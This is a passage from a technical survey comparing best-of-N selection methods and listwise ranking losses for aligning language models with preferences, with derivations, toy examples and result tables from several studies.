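$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The first term is the risk that the pool contains nothing good enough, which falls as N grows. The second is the damage from errors in the reward model, and it rises with N. The best compromise is an N of roughly $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. An ideal method would get this down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.001, and ignoring the constants, the shortfall is 0.01 instead of 0.001. The paper also constructs cases in which best-of-N does this badly at every N, so a sharper proof could not close the gap.

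The difficulty is that N controls two things at once: how widely the program searches and how far it trusts the reward model. The proposed remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates them. It aims at the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. The program first draws N responses and uses their scores to find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the probabilities add up to 1. It then goes through the responses in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Responses that score below the cutoff have no chance.

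The weight grows linearly with the score and can't exceed $R_{\max}/\beta$, so a very rare response stays rare. In the toy example with E, setting $\beta = 0.2$ gives a clear answer 99% of the time and the nonsense answer 1% of the time, even with unlimited samples. The average quality is 1.98, slightly above the best that best-of-N can reach. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the method's guarantee matches the ideal rate, and extra samples can't push performance below it. Unlike best-of-N, however, the method depends on the scale of the scores.

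The experiments support the remedy less clearly than the theory does. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, with 8,192 samples per problem and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single sample.

| Reward model | School maths, best-of-N | School maths, remedy | Competition maths, best-of-N | Competition maths, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
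| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

On school mathematics, best-of-N with the weakest reward model did worse than no selection, and the remedy prevented this drop. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did slightly better than the remedy. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison tuned $\beta$ for the remedy but left N fixed at a very large value for best-of-N. Choosing a better reward model mattered far more than choosing between the two methods.

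### Why best-of-N can also be optimal

A year later, Adam Block, one of the authors of that analysis, helped reach a more favourable verdict. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a method by its true win rate against the reference model instead of its average true reward. They also measure the reward model differently, by the share of response pairs that it orders wrongly, with half weight for disagreements about ties. Call this share $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most

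$$N\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + \mathcal{E}_N, \qquad \mathcal{E}_N = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\max\left(0,\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - N\right)\right].$$

The second term is the part of $\pi^*$ that exceeds N times the reference probabilities. For the policy that always gives a clear answer in the toy example, the ratio is 5, so $\mathcal{E}_N$ is 0.2 at N = 4 and zero from N = 5 onwards. Sriraman and Block prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee a better trade-off between these two terms, apart from the logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is about as good as any such method can be.

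Both results are correct because one measures the loss in win rate and the other the loss in average reward. A win counts the same whatever the margin, whereas an average reward can depend heavily on a few extreme responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 were truly worth 1,000 points and the rest between 0 and 2. A policy that always found that response would have an average reward 500 times that of a policy that always gave a clear answer worth 2 points, but their win rates against the reference model would be nearly 100% and about 90%. The cases that make best-of-N suboptimal for average reward rely on rare responses like this, which barely affect the win rate.

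A reward model can also do well on one of the two error measures and badly on the other. Doubling all the scores changes the squared error but not the order of any pair, while tiny errors among nearly equal responses can reverse many pairs and leave the squared error close to zero. When every response is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both analyses find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. Both also find that it overoptimises when N is too large.

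Which result matters more depends on the use. Win rate suits a chat assistant whose users can prefer one answer to another but have no natural unit for how much better it is. It is a poor guide where a rare answer could do serious harm, because a disastrous response lowers it no more than one that is slightly worse than its rival.

Sriraman and Block also offer a simpler protection against overoptimisation. The program draws N responses, keeps the top $1/M$ of them by score and returns one of these at random. With $M = 5$ and a large pool, the toy model returns the nonsense answer E only 0.5% of the time, because E makes up that share of the top fifth. Drawing more samples doesn't change the share. The method uses only the order of the responses, and in specially constructed cases it can outperform InferenceTimePessimism on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. Developers still have to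 choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when large pools aren't a concern.

### Softer choices and pairwise judges

Best-of-N always returns the top response, and developers can adjust it only by changing N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second control by picking the winner at random, with response $i$ chosen with probability

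$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a temperature, unrelated to the cutoff above. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the method is ordinary best-of-N. When $\lambda$ is very large, the method picks each candidate with equal probability and so reproduces the reference model. From a pool of A, C, C and D with $\lambda = 1$, the method returns A 53% of the time, C 39% and D 7%.

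As N grows, the output distribution of soft best-of-N approaches the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = \lambda$, and the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The speed depends heavily on $\lambda$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 with 28 samples at $\lambda = 1$, but only with about 550,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$. In an example with three possible outputs, soft best-of-N came close to the best achievable balance of reward and divergence at every N, while ordinary best-of-N did so only at about 50 samples.

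A moderate $\lambda$ also limits overoptimisation, but because of the exponential, this protection weakens quickly as $\lambda$ falls. In the toy example with E and a very large pool, the method returns the nonsense answer 0.6% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 42% at $\lambda = 0.2$.

Some judges compare two responses at a time and give no scores. They can select from N candidates with a knockout tournament, which pairs them up, keeps the winner of each pair, and repeats until one remains. This takes N − 1 comparisons, so eight candidates need seven, while comparing every pair would take 28. If the judge is consistent, the winner is the one best-of-N would return, and the formulas above apply.

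When the judge is noisy, the draw affects which response wins. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with the toy scores, and the pool is again A, C, C and D. If A meets D first, it wins the tournament 64% of the time. If it meets C first, it wins 56% of the time, because it may then have to beat both Cs. The best of eight candidates must win three times in a row, so a judge that is right in 75% of comparisons picks it 42% of the time. With cyclic preferences, the draw can decide the winner even if the judge makes no random mistakes.

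### Gains and costs

Drawing more samples has quickly diminishing returns, even with a perfect judge. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of four samples is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 takes ten times as much compute and adds 0.7 standard deviations.

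With a real reward model, the extra samples can make the result worse. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) compared selection methods on Tülu 3 8B, an open model, using 1,024 samples per question and a general-purpose reward model. Their method, QAlign, starts with one response, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and accepts or rejects each rewrite according to the change in reward. It then takes a majority vote among the accepted responses or, on open-ended tasks, returns the one most similar to the rest.

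| Method | Competition maths | School maths | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6% | 74.3% | 53.5% |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 49.4% | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 87.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO-trained model with majority vote | 55.8% | 87.9% | 65.6% |

Faria and Smith report that QAlign improved on a single response by 57%, which puts the single-response average at about 43%. Best-of-N therefore gained about 11 points, while voting, which counts answers and needs no reward model, gained about 20. Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, so a smaller pool would probably have done better. With a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics, the decline came later, and best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while. Voting alone provides most of QAlign's lead over best-of-N, but it works best where answers have a definite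 final form.

Whether selection takes less compute than training depends on how many prompts the model will answer. The DPO training run for Tülu 3 8B took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Generating a 500-token response with a model of this size and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes roughly 1.6 × 10¹³. The training run used as much compute as about 1.1 million candidates, enough for 68,000 prompts at N = 16 but only about 1,100 at N = 1,024. A popular service soon answers more prompts than that. Selection makes more sense for occasional difficult questions, for models whose parameters are private, and for producing training data.

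### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Developers can avoid sampling N responses to every prompt by training a policy to produce in one attempt what best-of-N would have chosen. The simplest way is to run best-of-N on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected responses. This teaches the policy to cover everything that best-of-N might return, but it can leave too much probability on other responses. Sessa and colleagues combine this fine-tuning with a second objective, which rewards the policy's own samples for ranking high among the reference model's responses. Used alone, the second objective can make the policy collapse onto a few responses. In tests on news summarisation with N = 8, the combination brought the policy close to best-of-N by both measures of divergence.

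Imitating best-of-N directly for a large N would require many samples per prompt during training. BOND instead applies best-of-2 repeatedly, since best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4. Ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024, with no more than two samples compared at a time. In the practical version, each training step draws two responses from a slowly updated copy of the policy and one from the policy itself. The policy's response receives a penalty of log 16 only if it scores worse than both of the others. A response of median quality scores worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which matches the exact reward $\log F(y) = -\log 2$ at $F = 0.5$.

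On Gemma 7B, this method achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train Gemma 1.1 and several related open models. BoNBoN, which Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch proposed in 2024, does not use reinforcement learning. According to Sessa and colleagues, it fine-tunes the model on the best response in each pool and applies DPO to the pair formed by the best and worst responses. Training requires more of a reward model than selection does, because a reward model that selects good responses may still lead to slow learning if its scores are close together.

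Imitation removes the need to sample a large number of responses, N, but overoptimisation remains. Thirteen rounds of best-of-2 correspond to N = 8,192, the pool size at which the weakest reward model made Phi-3-Mini worse at school mathematics. Developers who train this way have to decide when to stop, as they would otherwise have to choose N.

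## Training a model to order candidates

A ranking loss compares the judge's fixed labels $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_K$ with the policy's scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, which change during training. The candidates are numbered from the one the judge rates best, $y_1$, to the one it rates worst, $y_K$. The score $s_i$ is the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(y_i)$ unless a method defines it differently.

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$:

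$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad g_i = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i}.$$

The gradients on the right depend on the model and the responses, and the loss determines only the pushes $g_i$. A positive push acts to raise a response's probability and a negative one to lower it, so the pushes show what a loss rewards and ignores.

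Suppose the judge ranks three of the toy answers, from best to worst, as A (clear), C (vague) and D (wrong). Partway through training, their scores are 0, 1 and −2. The policy has made D much less likely than before, but it has made C more likely instead of A, so its scores put those two in the wrong order.

### Pairwise hinge loss

The hinge loss takes every pair in which the judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ and requires a lead of at least $m$:

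$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \max\big(0,\; m - (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

Until the preferred response leads by $m$, it gets a push of +1 and the other response gets −1, however far behind the preferred response is. After that, the pair has no effect. With $m = 1$, only the pair of A and C produces a push in the example, because A already leads D by 2 and C leads D by 3.

SLiC (the calibration method from summarisation) and RRHF both use hinge losses. SLiC scores a response by its total log-probability and uses a positive margin, while RRHF scores it by its average log-probability per token and uses no margin. Both add an ordinary fine-tuning term to keep the model's text fluent.

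The choice of score matters most when responses differ in length. In the earlier example, one response is 50 words longer than the other, and every word has the same probability. If the judge prefers the longer response, its raw log-probability starts 5.3 lower, so SLiC with a margin of 1 starts with a loss of 6.3, most of it due to length. The averages per word are equal, so RRHF's loss is zero and the preference has no effect yet. Implicit rewards start at zero for both responses, whatever their length. Liu and colleagues used implicit rewards when they compared SLiC's loss with others.

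### Pairwise logistic loss

Applying the DPO loss to every pair in a list gives

$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big).$$

For each pair, the logistic loss pushes the preferred response's score $s_i$ up by $\sigma(s_j - s_i)$ and the other response's score $s_j$ down by the same amount. The push is 0.95 when the preferred response trails by 3, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when it leads by 3. The push is therefore largest for pairs in the wrong order but, unlike with the hinge loss, it keeps widening the gap when the order is already correct.

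In the example, the A–C pair contributes a push of 0.73, the A–D pair contributes 0.12, and the C–D pair contributes 0.05. The judge ranks the vague answer C below A but above D, so C gets a net push of −0.73 + 0.05 = −0.68.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, point out a weakness of averaging the loss over pairs. A loss below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees the correct order for a single pair, but an average loss below log 2 doesn't guarantee it for a longer list. In the example, the average loss over the three pairs is 0.50, although the policy still puts C above A.

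### Plackett-Luce loss and choices from a set

The Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Plackett-Luce model gives to the judge's ranking:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

At each stage of the ranking, the winner gets an upward push of 1 minus its probability of winning, and every other remaining candidate gets a downward push equal to its probability of winning. In the example, the first-stage probabilities are 0.26 for A, 0.71 for C and 0.04 for D, so most of the downward push falls on C.

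Listwise DPO applies this formula to implicit rewards. PRO, the method from *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, applies it to the average log-probability per token. Liu and colleagues group the two because they share a formula, but experiments described below showed a large gap between them.

The pairwise losses and Plackett-Luce use only the order of the labels, not their sizes. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the label lists (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The labels differ clearly in the first list and barely in the second, yet both lists give a Plackett-Luce loss of 1.40 with the example scores. Even when two responses are nearly tied, these losses train the policy to rank them in the order the judge happened to give.

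Judges are often surer of the best response than of the order of the rest. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, therefore train on only the first $k$ choices. With $k = 1$, the loss contrasts the winner with the whole set and ignores the order of the losers:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

Tang and Feng also tried a model of choice that depends on ranks alone, a version of the Mallows model. In this model, each step down the ranking multiplies a candidate's chance of selection by a factor $\phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. If $\phi$ is 0.5, three candidates have chances of 57%, 29% and 14%, however close or far apart they are in quality. A smoothed loss for the choice of the best response is

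$$-\log \phi(x) \sum_{j=2}^{K} \sigma(s_j - s_1).$$

Tang and Feng estimate $\phi(x)$ from the uncertainty of the language model's token predictions, and give more weight to prompts where that uncertainty is low.

Apart from this weight, each pair pushes hardest, by 0.25, when the two scores are equal. When the scores are 3 apart, the push falls to 0.05, even if they are in the wrong order, whereas the logistic loss would then push by 0.95. The Mallows loss thus limits the damage from mislabelled pairs, which is useful with a noisy judge, but it is slow to correct a policy that is badly wrong.

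### Softmax cross-entropy with graded labels

Another loss uses the label sizes to set a target for each candidate's share of the softmax:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\psi_i}{\sum_j \psi_j} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

This loss is lowest when the shares computed from the model's scores match those computed from the labels. For labels of 0.99 and 0.01, the scores must therefore differ by log 99, or about 4.6, while for labels of 0.51 and 0.49 they must differ by only 0.04. Unlike the logistic loss, this loss pushes the scores back together if the gap becomes too large.

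This loss works well in search, where most documents have a label of zero. But sampled responses are usually all plausible, so most of their labels are well above zero. Labels of 0.8 and 0.4 then give a target gap of only log 2, or about 0.69, even if the judge strongly prefers one response.

### DCG and NDCG

Search engineers have long needed to measure how good an ordering is when people mostly look at the top. Their standard measure, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), gives each item a gain of $2^{\psi_i} - 1$, which is 0 for a label of 0 and 1 for a label of 1. It then divides the gain by a discount that grows with the item's position $\tau(i)$ in the ordering under test:

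$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi_i} - 1}{\log_2(1 + \tau(i))}.$$

An item's weight is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.32 in eighth. DCG is highest when the items are in the judge's order. Dividing DCG by this maximum gives normalised DCG (NDCG), which is 1 for a perfect order.

| Policy's order | NDCG, labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | NDCG, labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
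| A, C, D (correct) | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| A, D, C | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| C, A, D | 0.83 | 0.996 |
| D, C, A | 0.61 | 0.989 |

A mistake at the top lowers NDCG more than one at the bottom, and mistakes among near-ties barely lower it. Even a reversed order scores 0.61 with clear labels, so a high NDCG on a short list is weak evidence of a good ranking.

### LambdaLoss

NDCG is hard to train on directly because it depends only on the order. A small change in the scores usually leaves the order as it was, so the gradient is zero. LambdaLoss gets around this by keeping the logistic loss on pairs and weighting each pair by its effect on DCG:

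$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(i))} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(j))}\right|.$$

The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is the amount DCG would change if the two responses swapped places. In the example with clear labels, the current order C, A, D has a DCG of 1.04, and swapping C and A would raise it to 1.25, so the pair has a weight of 0.21.

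The first factor makes the loss depend on the size of the labels. The gains of the first and last responses differ by about 0.98 for the labels (0.99, 0.50, 0.01), but by only about 0.02 for (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). With the example scores, the total loss is 0.30 for the first list and 0.005 for the second, so near-ties have little influence on training.

The second factor concentrates training on the top of the list. In a list of eight, it is about 21 times as large for the pair of responses in the first two places as for the pair in the last two. The positions come from the policy's scores, so the weights change as the policy learns. Liu and colleagues call DPO-style training with this loss LiPO-λ.

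### Smoothed NDCG

Other methods replace the abrupt steps in NDCG with gradual ones and then train on the smoothed measure. The simplest version, ApproxNDCG, replaces each position with a soft count of the responses ahead of it:

$$\hat\tau(j) = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \sigma\big(\alpha (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

In the example, the soft positions of C, A and D are 1.32, 1.85 and 2.83 at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 25$, they are almost exactly 1, 2 and 3.

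Permutative preference alignment (PPA), from a 2025 paper by Zhao, Wang and Yin, smooths the sorting step instead. It computes a table of weights that show how strongly each response belongs in each position. Each position then gets a weighted mixture of the responses' gains, which the DCG formula discounts as usual. PPA also rescales the table so that each response's weights add up to one. Without this rescaling, a small model's win rate against the model it started from fell from 64.3% to 57.3%.

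*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024), an earlier version of *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*, uses a sorting network to reach a similar loss. The network compares neighbours in a fixed order: first places 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, then places 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. An ordinary sorting network completely swaps two neighbours that are out of order, but this one swaps them partially, by an amount that depends on the score difference. If A (score 0) stands before C (score 1), a steepness setting of 1 gives a 94% swap, and the label in first place becomes 0.94 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.99, or 0.53. This number increases gradually as A's score rises, which gives the loss a gradient.

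Their full method, direct ranking preference optimisation (DRPO), also changes the score:

$$s(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|} + c\,q(y) - b\,V_{q(y)}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$, $q(y)$ is the judge's rank for $y$, counted from zero, and $V_{q(y)}$ is a running average of the per-token log-probabilities of past responses at that rank. The constants $c$ and $b$ are positive. The term $c\,q(y)$ adds more to the scores of worse responses, so a preferred response must lead by a margin that grows with the difference in rank. The score uses no reference model.

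Zhao and colleagues found that performance tended to decline as they smoothed NDCG less, even though the loss then approximated it more closely. The gradients vanished where the loss was flat and jumped at its steps, and the loss forced apart the scores of good responses with similar labels.

### The LiPO experiment

Liu and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these losses for language models. They tested five of the losses above and two pointwise ones, which give each response its own target:

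$$\sum_{i} (\psi_i - s_i)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sum_{i} \big[\psi_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1-\psi_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big].$$

The table shows how each of the seven losses pushes A, C and D in the running example. The sizes of the pushes are not directly comparable between losses, since developers can choose a different learning rate for each.

| Loss | Pushes with labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Pushes with labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
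|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | +1.98, −1.00, +4.02 | +1.02, −1.00, +4.98 |
| Pointwise sigmoid | +0.49, −0.23, −0.11 | +0.01, −0.23, +0.37 |
| Softmax | +0.40, −0.37, −0.03 | +0.08, −0.37, +0.29 |
| Pairwise hinge | +1.00, −1.00, 0 | the same |
| Pairwise logistic | +0.85, −0.68, −0.17 | the same |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.74, −0.66, −0.08 | the same |
| LambdaLoss | +0.17, −0.14, −0.02 | +0.003, −0.002, −0.001 |

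Squared error raises the score of the wrong answer D the most, because D's score of −2 is far below its target of 0.01. This loss does not depend on the order of the responses.

The experiment used T5, an older family of Google models. The policy had 770 million parameters, and the reward model that labelled its eight responses per prompt had 11 billion. The pairwise losses used all the pairs in a list, so every loss was trained on the same responses, labelled by the same reward model. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue.

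The figures below are win rates against the target responses from supervised fine-tuning. One set comes from the reward model that labelled the training data and was also used to choose which version of each policy to keep, so these win rates partly measure how well the policy learned to get high scores from that model. The other set comes from PaLM 2, a separate large language model.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
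|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise sigmoid | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The two pointwise losses did far worse than the pairwise ones, and their formulas suggest why. All scores are zero at the start of training and all labels are positive, so squared error first pushes every response up, including the worst. The sigmoid loss at first pushes up only responses with labels above 0.5, and it did better than squared error. The results count against these two ways of fitting implicit rewards to absolute targets, but they don't show that pointwise judgements are useless, since a ranking loss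 can use the order given by a judge's separate scores.

LambdaLoss came first on every measure, but in evaluations with PaLM 2 its lead over the logistic loss was only 1.2 points for summaries and 3.1 for dialogue. Plackett-Luce was no better than the logistic loss. Most of the losses gave better results when the lists grew beyond two responses, though only LambdaLoss kept improving steadily up to eight. Holding either the gain difference or the discount difference in its weight constant gave worse results.

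People also compared the outputs of the three leading policies side by side. For summaries, they chose LambdaLoss as the best 40% of the time, the logistic loss 19% and Plackett-Luce 16%, and had no clear preference otherwise. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. Average quality ratings for summaries were much closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 on a five-point scale.

The advantage shrank with a larger policy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with an 11-billion-parameter policy, people chose LambdaLoss 27% of the time and the logistic loss 25%. In PaLM 2's evaluations, LambdaLoss still led by 1.4 points for summaries and 1.0 for dialogue.

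A further test used human rankings of three responses. Rankings don't measure how much better one response is than another, so Liu and colleagues gave the three ranks evenly spaced labels. LambdaLoss won 27.1% of comparisons and the logistic loss 25.5%, but the test had only 155 prompts, so the gap amounts to two or three prompts.

### Later comparisons

Zhao and colleagues compared PPA with other losses on lists of eight responses labelled by a reward model. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and measured win rates against the model before preference training.

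| Loss | Pairwise reward model | Scoring reward model | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, all pairs | 73.0% | 74.4% | 59.6% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 72.8% | 75.0% | 60.2% |
| Plackett-Luce | 72.5% | 74.8% | 59.8% |
| LambdaLoss | 71.8% | 72.7% | 60.4% |
| PPA | 74.3% | 75.6% | 61.3% |

PPA led on all three measures, by 0.5 to 1.4 points over the next best loss. The reward model used for scoring had also labelled the training data. LambdaLoss, which won the T5 experiment, came last on two of the three measures. Human raters preferred PPA's responses to DPO's 55% of the time and to LiPO-λ's 54% of the time. They judged 300 pairs across three matchups, or about 100 per matchup, so the margin of error is roughly ten points and neither preference is distinguishable from an even split.

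In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, an earlier version of the same paper, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) also trained Mistral 7B with DPO, choosing the pairs in several ways. They averaged win rates over four measures. Training on only the best and worst of eight responses gave 67.4%, pairing the best response with each of the other seven gave 79.2%, and using all 28 pairs gave 78.3%. Since seven pairs did as well as 28, the gain seems to have come from showing the model more responses rather than from adding comparisons between them.

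Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from that of the score. They used eight responses per prompt and had GPT-4 compare each policy's dialogue replies with the dataset's preferred replies. For Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small open model, the full DRPO method won 42.8% of comparisons, and DRPO with implicit rewards in place of its own score won 38.3%. PiRank, another smoothed ranking loss, won 26.1% with implicit rewards but 42.4% with DRPO's score. PRO won 28.4%, while listwise DPO, which uses the same formula with implicit rewards, won 35.7%. The choice of score can therefore matter more than the choice of ranking loss. Changing the shape of DRPO's discount moved its win rate by at most three points, which is within the margin of error.

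On the larger Mistral 7B, DRPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for DPO. DPO had one pair of responses per prompt, while the list methods had four responses, so the extra responses could explain most of the gap between DPO and the list methods.

Tang and Feng used Llama 3 8B and five responses per prompt, which a reward model had ranked. They tested on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. GPT-4.1-mini judged the first three columns of win rates below, and GPT-5-mini judged the fourth.

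| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | not tested | 11.5 |
| Softmax, best against the set | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 3.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% | 3.5 |
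| Mallows, best and worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 1.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% | 3.5 |

The Mallows loss on the top two choices beat DPO by nearly 13 points in raw win rate. Two thirds of that gain came from replacing DPO's loss with the Mallows loss on the same single pair, without using the longer list. Adjusting for length reduced the total gain to 0.7 points, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the gain disappeared. Results for other models were mixed. After the length adjustment, the Mallows loss still led DPO by six points with Mistral 7B but fell two points behind with Gemma 2 9B.

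The poor result for DPO on all pairs conflicts with the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, in which extra pairs helped. This may be because Tang and Feng seem to have treated each pair as a separate example. Naming the best and second best of five responses implies seven pairs, and training took between seven and eight times as long as with one pair. The model would then have seen the same top responses repeatedly, which made Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfit. A loss that sums over all pairs in a list processes each response only once, so it should take about 3.5 hours, like the other list methods. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to arrange the pairs than about whether lists are better.

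### How much a list adds to its pairs

To compare list losses fairly with the pairwise loss, both must be trained on the same responses, and the pairwise loss must use all the pairs among them. Nine of the experiments above meet this condition. The table shows their win rates, as judged by PaLM 2 for Liu and colleagues, as judged by GPT-4 for Zhou and colleagues, and averaged over all measures for Zhao and colleagues. The last column gives the best result from LambdaLoss or a smoothed NDCG loss, always with implicit rewards as scores.

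| Experiment | One pair | All pairs, logistic | Plackett-Luce | Best DCG-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, T5 770M, summaries | | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Liu, T5 770M, dialogue | | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Liu, T5 11B, summaries | | 82.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| Liu, T5 11B, dialogue | | 68.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Zhou, Qwen1.5 0.5B | 28.3% | 33.9% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| Zhou, Qwen1.5 1.8B | 47.6% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 63.0% |
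| Zhao, Qwen2 0.5B | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.2% | 60.2% |
| Zhao, Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 78.3% | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Zhao, Llama 3.1 8B | | 69.0% | 69.0% | 70.4% |

Training on all pairs instead of one added 1.6 to 10.9 points. Replacing the pairwise loss with Plackett-Luce then made no difference on average. The best DCG-based loss added 1.0 to 6.8 points over training on all pairs, with a median of 1.5. Even these figures probably overstate the benefit, because the column shows whichever DCG-based loss scored highest in each row, and in most rows that was the method the study was written to promote. The two largest gains come from the Qwen1.5 experiments, whose results have margins of error of several points.

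List losses therefore seem to offer a small improvement over using every pair, and most of the benefit of a list comes from the additional responses. List losses add little computing time, because most of the time is spent running the language model on the responses. Zhou and colleagues found that computing the loss for 256 examples took between 0.25 and 0.33 seconds with each of the eight list methods they tried.

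The evidence is less clear on whether judges need to rank the whole list. With five responses, Tang and Feng got a raw win rate of 53.0% from the top two places, 52.6% from the top three and 51.1% from the complete order, but the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues found some value in the lower places. PPA's win rate on Qwen2 0.5B fell from 64.3% to 61.9% when it counted only the top four of eight positions. Their labels came from a reward model, which can score eight responses as reliably as two. People may find the lower places harder to order, in which case the extra ranks would add more noise.

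## Near-copies, ties and distinct alternatives

The Plackett-Luce and softmax losses treat every response on a list as a separate option, even if some are near-copies of others. When two responses say the same thing, these losses can misrepresent what people chose.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The trouble comes from the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that a new option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. In the version that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, for any two lists $S$ and $S'$ that both contain $y$ and $y'$,

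$$\frac{P(y \mid S)}{P(y' \mid S)} = \frac{P(y \mid S')}{P(y' \mid S')}.$$

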